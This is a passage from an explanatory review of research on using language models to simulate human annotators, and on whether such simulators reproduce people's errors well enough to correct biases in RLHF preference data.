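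Predicting the majority view is not enough to correct a bias. If a simulator picks A whether it plays someone who prefers A or someone who prefers B, a vote for A is no evidence of what the annotator prefers.

In this example, two annotators picked at random agree 53% of the time. A simulated annotator should match this rate, because one that behaved exactly like another person would agree with people equally often. A simulator can score higher, up to 62% here, by siding with the majority, but only if its choices vary less than those of real annotators. For a simulation of a specific person, the ceiling is how often that person makes the same choice when shown the same pair again.

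The ceiling has to be set for each task because it varies widely. *Similarity as Reward Alignment* (2025) puts realistic disagreement among human labellers at around 25%. But Jha (2026) found in *Whose Gold?* that two screened experts disagreed on 50.1% of pairs in MultiPref, a public dataset of comparisons between chatbot answers.

A simulator that matches the spread of real answers on every question may still not resemble any real group of people. Kumagae and Kaneko (2026), in *Silicon Samples Match the Answers but Not the Respondents*, had six language models answer 100 questions from each of two US surveys while playing people with given demographic traits. They treated each person's full set of answers as a point and measured the distance from real respondents to the nearest simulated one. They divided this by the distance from real respondents to the nearest other real respondent, taking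 the 95th percentile of each distance. A ratio of 1 means the simulated people are as close to the real respondents as a second sample of real people would be.

The language models' ratios were between 1.20 and 1.28 on one survey and between 1.28 and 1.37 on the other. Drawing every answer independently from the real distribution gave lower ratios, 1.16 and 1.25, even though simulated people made this way have no consistent views. Kumagae and Kaneko then adjusted the models' answers so that the spread on each question matched the human one. The ratios fell, but only to 1.13 at best. A statistical model that also captured how answers to pairs of questions are related reached 1.04 and 1.09. Because it was fitted to the same respondents, its results indicate what is possible and are not a fair comparison with the language models.

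A panel of simulated annotators could likewise give the right share of votes on every pair and still misrepresent whether the people who favour confident answers also favour long ones.

### Predicting a named annotator

*PersonaJudge* (He, Qi and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a language model can predict individuals' judgements from examples of their past ones. The researchers recruited 32 trained annotators to compare chatbot answers from the Anthropic-HH dataset. One set of conversations was judged for helpfulness and another for harmlessness. Each task had 21 annotators, and ten people did both. Annotators made 100 judgements per task, 4,200 in all, and could choose A, B or neutral. The interface recorded what they opened and how long they looked at it. Afterwards, they watched a replay of their session and explained their decisions aloud.

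The researchers gave a model one, two, four or eight of a person's judgements as demonstrations. The model then predicted whether the person would have a preference on a new pair and, if so, which answer they would choose. The demonstrations came from 40 of the person's judgements and the test pairs from the other 60. The researchers tested every combination of four kinds of demonstration, four quantities and four models, 64 in all. Running each combination on every test judgement took 161,280 simulations.

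| What the model received | Harmlessness choices predicted | Helpfulness choices predicted |
|---|---|---|
| No demonstrations | 45.2% | 49.6% |
| Past choices | 48.9% | 50.1% |
| Past choices and interface records | 45.7% | 49.2% |
| Past choices and spoken reasoning | 50.5% | 53.7% |
| All three | 46.9% | 51.0% |

Random guessing would score 33%. The interface records made predictions worse. The spoken reasoning improved them but took about five times as long to collect.

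Across all 64 combinations, demonstrations improved accuracy by an average of 2.8 points on harmlessness and 1.4 on helpfulness. The largest gain was 9.9 points on harmlessness, where eight demonstrations with reasoning raised Claude 3.5 Sonnet's accuracy from 48.2% to 58.1%. The same setup gained 5.8 points on helpfulness. He and colleagues chose this setup by comparing scores on the test judgements, which tends to overstate the best setup's gain, and the 9.9-point gain was only just statistically significant (p = 0.046).

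Some of the improvement came from information about the individual annotator. When the demonstrations came from other annotators, accuracy was 2.8 points lower on harmlessness and 4.4 points lower on helpfulness. But PersonaJudge did not significantly beat the much simpler method of always guessing that annotator's most common label.

Annotators disagreed with the majority label on 20% of harmlessness judgements and 23% of helpfulness judgements. The simulations predicted about 36% of these correctly. He and colleagues point out that predicting the majority label would get all of them wrong, though a random guess among three labels would get a third of them right. People who often dissented were harder to simulate on both tasks. This makes it harder to correct a bias that most annotators share, because the few who resist it are dissenters, and their votes are the most informative.

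He and colleagues did not ask anyone to judge the same pairs twice, so it isn't clear how far 58% is from the best achievable result. The four models date from 2024 and 2025, and newer ones may do better.

Training a model on one person's answers works better than showing it examples. Chen, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Human Label Variation as Stable Signal*, compared the two approaches on datasets in which four annotators had labelled pairs of sentences and explained each label. In one dataset, the annotators decided whether the second sentence followed from the first, contradicted it or did neither. Their agreement was moderate, with a kappa between 0.31 and 0.41 for each pair of annotators. (Kappa is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement.)

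Qwen3-4B, a small model, correctly predicted 47.2% of the labels when given only the annotator's ID number. Accuracy rose to 54.5% when it was given 50 of the annotator's past answers and a written profile, and to 63.8% when it was fine-tuned separately for each annotator. Chen and colleagues then trained it further to favour the target annotator's explanation over another annotator's explanation of the same label. This made its writing easier to recognise as that annotator's, but its label accuracy fell to 62.7%.

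A classifier that saw one human label and explanation named the right annotator 57% of the time, against 25% by chance. With the average of 50, its accuracy rose to 96%. It could also tell which annotator the fine-tuned model was imitating when it saw the imitations in groups, even though more than a third of their labels were wrong. A simulated annotator can therefore sound convincingly like a particular person but predict that person's votes poorly.

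### Describing the annotator by demographic group

Developers rarely have 50 explained judgements from every annotator. They are more likely to know each annotator's age, gender, race and education, which they can put in a prompt. Orlikowski, Pei and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Demographics*, tested whether such profiles help a model predict individuals' ratings. They combined five datasets containing 147,648 ratings from 2,614 people, who had rated texts for qualities such as politeness and offensiveness.

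Adding an annotator's profile to the prompt had inconsistent effects on the predictions of Llama 3 8B before fine-tuning. The researchers then fine-tuned the model on the text alone, the text with a profile, or the text with an arbitrary number identifying the annotator. For new texts rated by annotators in the training data, profiles improved the predictions a little and the numbers improved them much more. For annotators who weren't in the training data, profiles made almost no difference.

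The reason is that some profiles identified a single annotator. If only one annotator has a particular combination of age, gender, race and education, the model can learn to associate that combination with that person's rating habits. Most of the improvement was for these annotators, and profiles shared by many people helped little. Orlikowski and colleagues also note an earlier finding that such characteristics explain less than 10% of the variation in ratings on several of these tasks, so there may be little for a model to learn from them.

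Profiles could still help a model reproduce the spread of opinion within a group, even if they can't predict individuals. *LLM-as-a-Demographic* (Occhipinti, Piergentili and Guerini, 2026) tested this with 23 open-weight models on three of the same five tasks: intimacy, offensiveness and politeness. It compared the probabilities each model assigned to the five points of the scale with each demographic group's ratings. The similarity score runs from 0 to 1 and accounts for how far apart the two sets of ratings are on the scale.

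Without a profile, the models were closest to White and college-educated annotators. Adding a profile brought 10 of the 11 base models, which have had no training to follow instructions, closer to the groups they were meant to represent. Among the 12 instruction-tuned models, the kind developers normally use, it brought five closer, moved five further away and made no difference to two. The average effect on these models was close to zero, but profiles brought them closer to White annotators and to men, and moved them away from Black and Asian annotators and from women.

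The harm was greatest on offensiveness. Asking an instruction-tuned model to answer as a Black annotator lowered its similarity to Black annotators by 0.074, which is equivalent to moving 30% of the probability one point along the scale in the wrong direction. The next table compares how each group's offensiveness ratings really differed from the average with how far its profile moved the instruction-tuned models. Ratings run from 0 to 1:

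| Group | Real difference from the average | Shift caused by the profile |
|---|---|---|
| Black | +0.052 | +0.080 |
| White | −0.018 | −0.026 |
| Asian | −0.003 | +0.010 |
| Women | +0.003 | +0.039 |
| Men | +0.006 | −0.004 |

The models exaggerated how much Black annotators' ratings differed from the average. They also produced a difference for women, whose real ratings were almost exactly average. Occhipinti and colleagues interpret this as stereotyping.

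The models rated emails as much less polite than people did, averaging 0.38 against 0.58. Profiles often improved the match, but mostly because they tended to raise the models' ratings. Only 5 of the 11 profiles moved the ratings in the direction that the group actually differed. A developer who saw only the better scores might have concluded that the models had learned how each group judges politeness.

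These comparisons use about six ratings per text, so a group's "spread" on one text may come from two or three people. The main pattern held when Occhipinti and colleagues used a simpler measure, whether the model's most likely rating matched the group's most common one. Which group is closest may be less stable across datasets. In content moderation, *The Ghost Annotator* (2026) profiled models on different datasets from the annotators' and found that they were consistently closest to women aged 30 to 50 from Oceania and furthest from men aged 18 to 30 from sub-Saharan Africa. When it profiled them on the same dataset as the annotators, the pattern varied by model.

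### Which people should a simulator match?

A fidelity score also depends on which annotators the developer hired. In MultiPref, two crowdworkers and two experts judged each of 10,461 pairs. Jha kept the 2,885 pairs on which the two crowdworkers agreed with each other and the two experts agreed with each other. The crowdworkers and the experts gave different labels on 23.6% of these pairs and chose opposite winners on 9.2%. In a second dataset, MT-Bench, the benchmark's authors and recruited experts gave different labels on 30.5% of such items and chose opposite winners on 8.5%.

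Some of these differences are probably unrelated to expertise. Experts disagree so often that a second pair would also have contradicted the first on some items, but two experts per item are too few to estimate how often this would happen.

Jha also tested three open-weight models as AI judges, without asking them to imitate anyone. All three agreed with the crowdworkers more often than with the experts, by 3.7 to 6.9 percentage points. The judge with the largest difference agreed with the crowdworkers 54% of the time and with the experts 47% of the time, so its developer could truthfully report either figure as its agreement with people. Small changes to the test had larger effects. Swapping the order of the two answers reversed the judges' preference on 24 to 45% of items. When one judge gave a bare answer instead of a structured one, it repeated its earlier verdict only 47% of the time.

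Despite this disagreement, crowdworkers and experts ranked the six chatbots in MultiPref in the same order. Jha calculated that this was partly luck. Switching annotator groups had a 28% chance of changing the order of six chatbots, and would have an 86% chance with ten and over 99.9% with twenty. Jha suspects that the choice of annotators matters more for reward models, because they learn from individual labels while rankings average over many comparisons, but did not test this.

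### Do conclusions from simulated annotators hold with people?

A simulator that often disagrees with people can still be useful if it leads researchers to the same conclusions as human feedback would. *AlpacaFarm* (2023), an early system for developing training methods with simulated feedback, applied this standard by checking whether training methods ranked in the same order under simulated and human feedback. It also added random noise to the simulated choices used in training, but such noise can't reproduce a bias that annotators share.

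Earlier work on robots and games found that human and simulated feedback could produce different results. In *Deep reinforcement learning from human preferences* (2017), human labels ranged from half as efficient as error-free simulated ones to equally efficient, except on one task where they were better, apparently because the instructions told people to prefer a robot that was standing upright. In *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari* (2018), human feedback led to worse play than simulated feedback. Random mistakes on 5 to 10% of the human labels explained only part of the difference.

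Metcalf, Sarabia and colleagues (2024), in *Can You Rely on Synthetic Labellers in Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning?*, looked more closely at when the two diverge. They trained a simulated two-legged robot to stand, walk and run. The simulated labeller was a simple rule that always chose the behaviour with the higher true reward. The human label for each pair was the majority choice of 50 people. Training used ten rounds of 100 labels, and a score of 1 means that the robot did as well as one trained on the true reward:

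| Stage of training | Source of labels | Stand | Walk | Run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Up to the last round of feedback | People | 0.59 | 0.56 | 0.40 |
| Up to the last round of feedback | Simulated | 0.60 | 0.54 | 0.42 |
| After the last round | People | 0.61 | 0.80 | 0.53 |
| After the last round | Simulated | 0.96 | 0.91 | 0.60 |

Early in training, the simulated labeller seemed an excellent substitute for people, although people's labels gave better results on all three tasks after the first round, when the robot's movements were still mostly random. People's labels gave worse results than the simulated ones later, when both behaviours in a pair were close to the goal and harder to tell apart, and the robot people had trained to walk was running instead.

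Since each human label combined 50 votes, careless mistakes by individuals are unlikely to explain much of the gap. Using only the pairs on which people agreed strongly didn't meaningfully improve the results. The simulation was least accurate for the best behaviour, which is worrying for RLHF because developers of language models mostly collect feedback on answers that are already good.

Ye, Laidlaw and Steinhardt (2025), in *Iterative Label Refinement Matters More Than Preference Optimization Under Weak Supervision*, used language models in place of unreliable people, then repeated part of the work with real people. A small model wrote example answers for a larger model to learn from, and another small model compared the larger model's outputs. Training on the examples worked fairly well, but further training with DPO on the comparisons brought little or no improvement. Ye and colleagues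 proposed using the comparisons to improve the examples instead. If the comparing model preferred the larger model's answer to the original example, they replaced the example with that answer, then retrained the larger model from the start. This method beat DPO in all four settings, which covered mathematics, database code and following instructions safely.

In the human version, people wrote answers to 1,000 instructions, taking one to two minutes each, and compared answers in 30 to 60 seconds. The paper's method beat DPO again, so the main conclusion held. But the results most resembled a different simulated case, in which the examples were unreliable and the comparisons were accurate. People in a hurry wrote poor answers but could still tell which of two answers was better. The small models had therefore predicted which method would win but given a misleading picture of how people make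 mistakes, which is what a developer would need to know to correct the comparisons.

### Accurate on average, wrong where it matters

Developers usually judge a simulated annotator by its overall accuracy, but Yang and Wang (2026), in *Benchmark Illusion*, show how misleading that can be. They simulated a study in which an AI system reads 10,000 patients' notes and labels which patients had a bad reaction, so that a researcher can estimate how much a new drug raises the risk. The true effect was 1.0, measured in log-odds:

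| Labeller | Accuracy | Estimated effect |
|---|---|---|
| Reverses 15% of labels at random | 85.0% | 0.62 |
| Misses 25% of reactions among patients on the new drug and 1% among the others | 93.6% | 0.37 |
| Misses 3% of reactions among patients on the new drug and 30% among the others | 93.8% | 1.43 |

The first labeller's random errors pulled the estimate towards zero. The second labeller made fewer than half as many errors but distorted the result more, because its errors depended on which drug the patient had taken, the variable the researcher was studying. The third was as accurate as the second but exaggerated the effect.

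Yang and Wang found a similar problem in real data. They had eight language models re-mark essays from a trial of a literacy programme in 30 US schools. The programme's effect was 0.44 with the original human marks. All eight models' marks also showed a benefit, but a smaller one, ranging from 0.19 to 0.35. The model whose marks correlated best with the human marks (0.73) gave a fairly low estimate, and the highest estimate came from a model with a correlation of 0.65.

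A simulated annotator can agree with people on most choices and still miss a bias that a developer may want to measure. Suppose that a fifth of the pairs in a dataset match a confident answer with an equally correct hedged one, and that people choose the confident answer in 82% of them, a lean of 1.5 in log-odds. A simulated annotator copies people's choices on all the other pairs, but on these it switches some choices from the confident answer to the hedged one, so that each wins half the time. This changes 32% of the choices on a fifth of the pairs, so the simulator still matches people 93.6% of the time, but a developer who used it to measure the lean would find none. A simulator that reversed 15% of all choices at random would match people only 85% of the time, but the developer would still find a lean of about 1.

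## Do language models make the errors that people make?

A simulated annotator can help correct a bias only if it errs on the same pairs as people, in the same direction and by roughly the same amount. Psychologists have measured people's errors for decades, often using choices about money, and researchers now give language models the same problems.

Suppose someone can take $27 for certain or accept a gamble that pays $25 nine times in ten and $92 otherwise. The gamble's expected value, its average payout over many plays, is 0.9 × $25 + 0.1 × $92 = $31.70. Someone who wants the most money on average should accept it, but some people prefer the certain $27. A researcher can ask a language model three questions about this problem, and a good answer to one doesn't guarantee a good answer to the others:

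| Question to the model | What the answer shows | Use in correcting votes |
|---|---|---|
| Which option do you choose? | The model's own choice | Stands in for a person's choice when the model role-plays an annotator |
| Which option will people choose? | Its prediction of people's choices | Supplies the error rates for Bayes' rule |
| Someone took the $27. What do they want? | Its inference from a choice to a preference | Replaces the calculation with the model's own judgement |

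### Predicting what people will choose

Liu, Geng and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Assume People Are More Rational Than We Really Are*, tested predictions on a dataset of 13,006 choices between gambles. At least 15 people had answered each problem, and the researchers used the 9,831 problems that stated all the odds and gave participants feedback. They asked five models to predict a participant's choice, and asked most of them also to estimate the share of people choosing each option and to choose for themselves. The table shows how the predictions of single choices correlated with people's real choices and with the option of higher expected value, when the models reasoned in writing first:

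| Source of the choices | Correlation with people's choices | Correlation with expected value |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 0.46 | 0.57 |
| Llama-3-70B | 0.62 | 0.80 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 0.58 | 0.76 |
| GPT-4-Turbo | 0.64 | 0.93 |
| GPT-4o | 0.61 | 0.94 |
| People | – | 0.48 |

All five models predicted that people would follow expected value more closely than they did, and the two GPT-4 models overestimated this the most. The results were similar when the models estimated the share of people who would choose each option or made the choices themselves.

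Without written reasoning, the predictions were less rational but no more humanlike. GPT-4-Turbo's answers suggested that it sometimes ignored the probabilities. Reasoning raised its correlation with people's choices from 0.60 to 0.64, but its squared error also rose, from 0.137 to 0.160. With reasoning, the models gave the same answer each time they were asked the same question, so they predicted 0% or 100% even where people were divided. Oddly, when Liu and colleagues asked GPT-4o to predict the choices of monkeys, its answers came closer to people's actual choices.

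An overly rational simulator can almost eliminate a correction. In the earlier example of Bayes' rule, a vote for A meant only a 58% chance that the voter preferred A, because people who preferred B still chose A 70% of the time. A simulator that predicts people will choose what they prefer might put that 70% at 10%, which would raise the chance that the voter preferred A to 90%.

Liu and colleagues suggest that models may learn this assumption from books and articles whose editors have removed the mistakes. Earlier psychology research found that people make a similar error about one another, expecting others to be closer to indifferent about risk than they are. *Can we use LLMs to bootstrap reinforcement learning?* (2025) found that language models predicted people's health behaviour about as well as human raters did, and that both fell short of the real data. A developer therefore can't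 validate a simulated annotator by asking whether its choices look realistic, because the person checking may also expect too few mistakes.

### Working out what people want

For the reverse task, Liu and colleagues borrowed an experiment in which people saw 47 of another person's choices. In one, the person took candy X and gave up a bag containing candies A and B. That choice suggests the person likes X more than if they had taken it when nothing else was on offer. Participants ranked the choices by how strongly each suggested that the person liked X. The models compared the choices two at a time, and the researchers turned the comparisons into a ranking. A second version replaced the candies with electric shocks.

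When GPT-4o reasoned in writing, its ranking correlated with people's at 0.97 for candies and 0.87 for shocks. Both rankings also resembled one that the researchers calculated with Bayes' rule, assuming the Boltzmann-rational model with β = 1. For candies, the correlation with the calculated ranking was 0.98 for people and 0.95 for GPT-4o.

GPT-4o interpreted choices much as people do, which is also close to how standard RLHF interprets them. If a developer simply asks such a model what an annotator wanted, the answer may rest on the same assumption that the correction was supposed to replace. The experiment doesn't show that this is unavoidable, since nothing about the candies would have led anyone to make a mistake. A model might allow for a bias if the prompt described one.

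### How newer models choose

Liu and colleagues ran these experiments on models from 2024, and nobody seems to have published a repeat of the prediction test on current models. Most later studies measure the models' own choices, which matter mainly for role-play.

In *Mind the (DH) Gap!*, Ge, Zhang and Vorobeychik (2026) gave 20 models and 360 people the same gambles. Reasoning models such as GPT-5.1, which developers train to work through problems step by step, made choices that closely followed expected value, with correlations of 0.86 to 1. The correlation was below 0.5 for conversational models such as GPT-4.1 and 0.14 for people. The human figure was probably so low because the researchers had picked gambles on which people depart from expected value.

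The conversational models' choices were not much closer to people's, however. Among the leading models of both kinds, the highest correlation with people's choices was 0.42. The conversational models also changed their choices far more than people did when the researchers swapped the order of the options or described gains as losses. A developer who avoids reasoning models because they make too few errors may therefore get errors that people don't make. Comparisons between related open models suggested that the main difference between the two groups was training in mathematical reasoning. The study used only three basic pairs of gambles, so the exact correlations may not hold for others.

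People typically weigh a loss about twice as heavily as an equal gain. Marks and Vollberg (2026), in *The psychophysics of affect in large language models*, estimated this weight from the choices of nine models, including GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash, and got values between 0.88 and 1.59. When the models rated how outcomes would feel, eight of the nine rated gains more intensely than equal losses, whereas people in the same task rate the two about equally. The researchers then had two of the models rate all the outcomes in a single prompt. One rated gains and losses about equally, and the other rated losses more intensely. A simulated bias can thus depend on whether the developer asks about items separately or together.

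Models sometimes have a stronger bias than people, or the opposite one. *Sparks of Rationality* (2026) reports that models avoided gambles with unknown odds almost completely. They also showed the reverse of the endowment effect, people's tendency to value a thing more once they own it. The review *LLM Consumer Behavior Theory* (2026) cites a finding that nudges, small changes in how options are presented, influence models more than they influence people. *Divergent Minds, Convergent Baselines* (2026) reports that models share money more fairly than people in economic games and cooperate more often, and that these differences have persisted across model generations and prompts.

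In other cases, models show the same bias as people, but less strongly. *Predicting Effects, Missing Distributions* (2025) describes simulations of people forecasting demand for a product. When demand is stable, forecasters should ignore random ups and downs, but people adjusted their forecasts by 59% of the difference between actual and forecast demand. All the models overreacted too, though less than people.

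When correcting feedback, the direction of a simulated bias matters more than its size. In the worked example, any estimate of the lean above 0.5 ranks the answers correctly, so a simulator that reproduced half of the true lean would be enough. A simulator that leaned the other way by 1 would increase the error, putting the confident answer ahead by 1.5 instead of 0.5.

### Human answers for other reasons

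A model can also match people on one problem but differ from them when the problem changes slightly. *Probing Outcome-Level Resemblance and Mechanism-Level Alignment in LLM Risk Decisions* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) showed this with the St. Petersburg game. A player pays a fee to toss a coin until it lands heads. The prize is $2 if the first toss is heads, and it doubles with each additional toss needed. Each possible ending adds $1 to the expected value (½ × $2, ¼ × $4 and so on), so the total is infinite, yet people offer only small sums to play.

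Most of the 28 models did the same. In the more random of two settings, 26 made a finite offer, and the median was $10. A second version of the game stopped after 20 tosses. This removes the largest prizes, so anyone who offered $10 before should now offer no more than that. But the shorter game's expected value, $21, is easy to calculate, and 26 of the 28 models based their offers on it, so many offered more for a worse game. Telling the models to answer as a human decision-maker often lowered their offers but left most of these patterns in place.

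This matters for RLHF because training changes the answers that annotators compare. A simulator that reproduced people's mistakes on earlier answers may not reproduce them once the newly trained model writes in a different style.

*Do LLMs Choose Like Humans?* (Sun, Shleifer and Belinkov, 2026) found a similar split in shopping decisions. Twelve models chose between standard and premium versions of products. The average model was more than twice as likely to choose the premium version when cues suggested pleasure, such as buying a treat after a small reward, as when they suggested a routine purchase. People shift in the same direction, and psychological theory holds that they do so because they care less about price and more about quality. To test whether models shift for the same reason, the researchers varied prices and product descriptions for ten of the models. Only 26% of the combinations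 of model and cue showed both a weaker response to price and a stronger response to quality. The researchers compared the models with a theory of human choice and did not collect new human data, so part of the mismatch could come from errors in the theory.

The differences were just as clear in a study that included people. *Large Language Models are Near-Optimal Decision-Makers with a Non-Human Learning Behavior* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) compared five models with 360 people on three standard psychological tests, with 120 people per test. In one, players draw cards from four decks and must discover that two of them lose money in the long run. All five models did better than people. By the end, people drew about equally from the two good decks, while each model clearly favoured one of them.

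In another test, players bet points on which colour of box hid a coin. When six of the ten boxes were one colour, people bet about a quarter of their points, and they bet more as the odds improved. OpenAI's o4-mini and DeepSeek's R1 bet around 90% of theirs whatever the odds. The models scored higher than people, but a researcher could learn little from them about when people become cautious.

### How training makes models less like people

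*Post-training makes large language models less human-like* (Binz, Akata and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest test of how well models predict people's responses. The researchers assembled Psych-201, a collection of psychology experiments written out as text, with 25.9 million responses from 208,021 participants. They measured the probability a model gave to each response, and compared base models with versions that had gone through post-training, the later stage that turns them into assistants.

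Base models predicted people better than their post-trained versions in almost every comparison. The average gap was small, between 0.07 and 0.14 standard deviations depending on the type of post-training, but it is growing. In Alibaba's Qwen models, the gap for instruction-trained versions rose from 0.02 in the second generation to 0.16 in Qwen3.5, while the base models kept improving. Post-trained models give less varied answers, but this did not fully explain the gap.

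The gap was widest for language and reasoning tasks. Binz and colleagues suggest that base models pick up human shortcuts and biases from text, and that training for correct answers then overwrites them. RLHF is one kind of post-training, so a developer who simulates annotators with an ordinary chatbot is probably using a model that has become worse at predicting them. Descriptions of the participant, including age, education and questionnaire results, made almost no difference to the predictions.

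Training a language model on thousands of human choices can correct its assumption that people choose rationally, at least in the same kind of task. Zhu, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *Using Reinforcement Learning to Train Large Language Models to Explain Human Decisions*, used the same collection of gambles as Liu and colleagues to train a small Qwen model to predict the share of people choosing each option. On gambles it had not seen, its squared error was about 0.015, or a typical miss of 12 percentage points. GPT-4-Turbo's error with reasoning was 0.160, or a typical miss of 40 points, although the two studies used somewhat different sets of problems.

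### Centaur

*A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition* (Binz, Akata and colleagues, 2025) applies this approach across psychology. It introduces Centaur, a version of Llama 3.1 70B fine-tuned on text transcripts of 160 experiments, which cover 10.7 million choices by about 60,000 people. Centaur was trained to predict each choice from the instructions and everything that had happened in the session so far. The training counted only its predictions of people's responses, so it was not trained to write the instructions.

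The researchers held out a tenth of the participants for testing. Centaur assigned these people's choices a probability of 64% (geometric mean), compared with 56% for Llama without the training and 57% for specialised models that psychologists had designed for particular tasks. It beat the specialised models in all but one experiment. It also predicted people better than Llama did when the researchers changed a task's cover story, added a third option to a two-option game, or used a type of logic question that wasn't in the training data. In economic games, it predicted human responses with 64% accuracy but an artificial player's responses with only 35%, which suggests that it had learned something specific to people.

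Accurate predictions don't solve Christiano's problem of telling errors from preferences. Researchers can identify mistakes in most laboratory games because participants are given a goal, such as earning points, but people who vote on AI outputs often aren't given one.

### What the critics found

In *Not Yet AlphaFold for the Mind*, Namazova, Brondetta and colleagues (2025) object that good predictions don't make Centaur a good simulator. They give the example of a player who has to notice when the better of two slot machines becomes the worse one. A program that always predicts a repeat of the player's last choice will be right most of the time, because players rarely switch. But if the program plays by itself, it will stay with the bad machine forever.

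When Centaur played this game using its own past choices, it adapted only weakly after the switch, and in some runs not at all. Llama's play looked more natural, even though Centaur was better at predicting. This part of the study compared the models with a simple simulated learner, so it doesn't directly show a difference from people.

In a second game, which did have human data, people explored more at the start when they knew they had six choices left than when they had one. Centaur, playing alone, did not reproduce this difference or people's improvement over the course of the game. Binz and colleagues had reported success on the same game because Centaur's average score was within three points of people's and its level of exploration was similar. The two teams measured different things, and a player can score about as well as people do without making choices in the same pattern.

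The third test was a card-sorting task that Centaur had not trained on. Players must work out a hidden rule that changes without warning. Centaur stuck to old rules and abandoned correct ones much more often than people did. A specialised model was better than Centaur at both predicting people and playing like them.

How much a simulator's errors matter depends on what the developer wants to do. In slot-machine games, small errors build up because each choice affects what the player learns next. Annotators mostly judge separate pairs, so errors have less chance to accumulate. A developer correcting existing votes can also show the simulator the annotator's real past votes, as in Centaur's prediction tests, but a developer who wants to replace annotators altogether has no such votes.

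Other critics question what Centaur has learned. Two teams found that it kept much of its accuracy when they removed the instructions or left only the past choices, which suggested it was exploiting patterns in the sequence of responses. Orr, Cranford and colleagues (2025), in *Not Even Wrong*, argue that Centaur models behaviour without proposing any mechanism of thought, so it can't lead to a theory of the mind. Da Pelo, Donvito and colleagues (2026), in *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS*, add that other language models came close to Centaur's fit on one well-known task when given information about the task's structure but no training on the task.

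A developer can correct votes without a theory of the mind, and Namazova and colleagues accept that a simulator could be useful without explaining anything. But the simulator's predictions must hold for new kinds of answers, and there is less reason to expect that if the model arrives at human choices through a different process than people do.

### Replies and smaller models

*Small Foundation Models of Human Cognition and Behaviour* (Oh and Gobet, 2026) tested more thoroughly the criticism that such models exploit patterns. Oh and Gobet trained fourteen smaller models on Centaur's data and removed parts of the text in 27 experiments. Without the instructions, the models kept 84% of their advantage over chance. When the researchers also replaced the details of what participants saw and the feedback they got with vague placeholders, performance fell below chance. The models therefore relied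 on the content of the task, contrary to the simplest version of the criticism.

Removing the instructions reduced performance only slightly, though, which could be a problem for simulated annotators. A developer would normally use the instructions to say who the annotator is and what they should look for. A model that mostly infers the task from earlier responses might make little use of either.

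Oh and Gobet also found that predicting people's behavior on familiar tasks doesn't require a large model. One with 0.6 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model, could match their reproduction of the 70-billion-parameter Centaur on new participants. All fourteen of their trained models beat an untrained 14-billion-parameter model on familiar tasks, but only three beat it on 18 experiments from outside the training data. They conclude that such models are trustworthy for the kinds of experiment in their training data and "unvalidated beyond them".

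Centaur itself has done better on new tasks. Binz and colleagues (2026) found that its training improved its predictions on unseen tasks by an average of 0.28 standard deviations. This shows that the training helps a large model, but not that the predictions are accurate enough to correct anyone's votes.

Rmus, Hardy and colleagues (2026), a team that includes two of Centaur's creators, offer a further defence in *Process Matters More Than Output for Distinguishing Humans from Machines*. They gave 30 short tasks to 97 people and to GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5. On 13 tasks, the models' scores were statistically indistinguishable from people's. A classifier using only the scores on these tasks could barely tell people from models (0.55, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect). With details of how each player behaved, such as whether they switched after a loss, it reached 0.88.

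On three tasks that could be put into text, Centaur behaved much more like people than the leading models did. Its average difference from people was 0.44 standard deviations, compared with 1.07 for Gemini, 1.36 for GPT-5 and 1.65 for Claude. One task was a card-sorting task like the one Namazova and colleagues had used to criticise Centaur. So Centaur can imitate people poorly and still do it better than an ordinary chatbot.

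Rmus and colleagues then trained other models directly on these tasks. Training them to imitate people's individual choices reduced the difference to 0.40, and adding a penalty for every behavioural detail that didn't match people's reduced it to 0.22. On a task the models hadn't been trained on, the differences rose to 0.62 and 0.66, and the penalty no longer helped. A developer who already knows what errors people make can train a model to make the same ones, but the training may not transfer to another task.

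### From gambles to AI outputs

No one has yet tested whether any of these models can predict people's errors in judging AI outputs. Errors in comparing two chatbot answers are probably harder to predict than errors in choosing between gambles. The description of a gamble includes every relevant fact, so mistakes come from how people weigh those facts. But an annotator who approves a wrong answer about surgery may weigh everything sensibly and still lack a fact, so a simulator has to work out which facts that annotator lacks. Errors may also depend on a single phrase in a long answer, or on how much time the annotator had.

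Agreement with ordinary preference labels doesn't show whether a language model makes the errors that people make, because those labels mix errors with differences in taste. Questions with known answers would allow a direct test. Researchers could pair correct answers with wrong ones, vary features such as confidence and length, and have a simulator predict how often annotators will choose the wrong answer in each pair. They would then compare the predictions with real votes separately for each feature, including features absent from the simulator's training. Passing this test would at least show that the simulator can predict when a confident tone misleads people.

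## Does simulation only move the wrong assumption to a new place?

Votes alone aren't enough to separate what annotators want from the mistakes they make, so every correction needs a model of the annotator that comes from outside the votes. Standard RLHF uses a formula with a single number, β, while the corrections described so far mostly use a language model. A sceptic could object that this gains nothing, because the inference still rests on an unproven assumption about people, now inside a network that nobody can read.

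Steinhardt and Evans (2017) gave an early example of such a hidden assumption in *Model Mis-specification and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. Suppose an AI system learns people's values from videos, one of which shows a pilot hitting back at an attacker by reflex. Whether a reflex reveals anything about the pilot's values is debatable. A developer who uses ready-made software to identify the pilot's actions adopts whatever answer the software's categories imply, probably without noticing the question.

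### What replaces β

Anyone who reads the choice formula can work out what it leaves out, such as any effect of tone. The assumptions behind a correction by a language model are spread over more places:

| Where the assumption sits | What the developer assumes |
|---|---|
| The number β (standard RLHF) | Mistakes depend only on the gap in reward |
| The prompt | What the imagined annotator wants and knows, and how long they take |
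| The language model's training data | The data gave the model an accurate picture of people's mistakes |
| The list of biases | Influences that aren't on the list reflect what people want |
| The calibration examples | People err on the labelled questions much as they do on the others |
| The detector's threshold θ and steepness k | How suspicious a vote must look before it loses its influence |
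| The starting estimate in Bayes' rule | How likely each preference is before anyone votes |

A bias detector needs no starting estimate and a simulated annotator needs no threshold, but either one involves several of these choices.

Much can depend on the threshold θ, even though it looks like a technical detail. Horter and colleagues chose θ and the steepness k by trying many combinations and keeping the one that best separated correct from biased answers on validation questions. They note that the best values may differ between datasets and between groups of annotators. With their k of 30, a vote with a bias score of 0.45 has a β of 0.18 when θ is 0.40 and 0.82 when θ is 0.50. A developer without an answer key could not use the same test to choose between those two thresholds.

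### One wrong rate and a hundred votes

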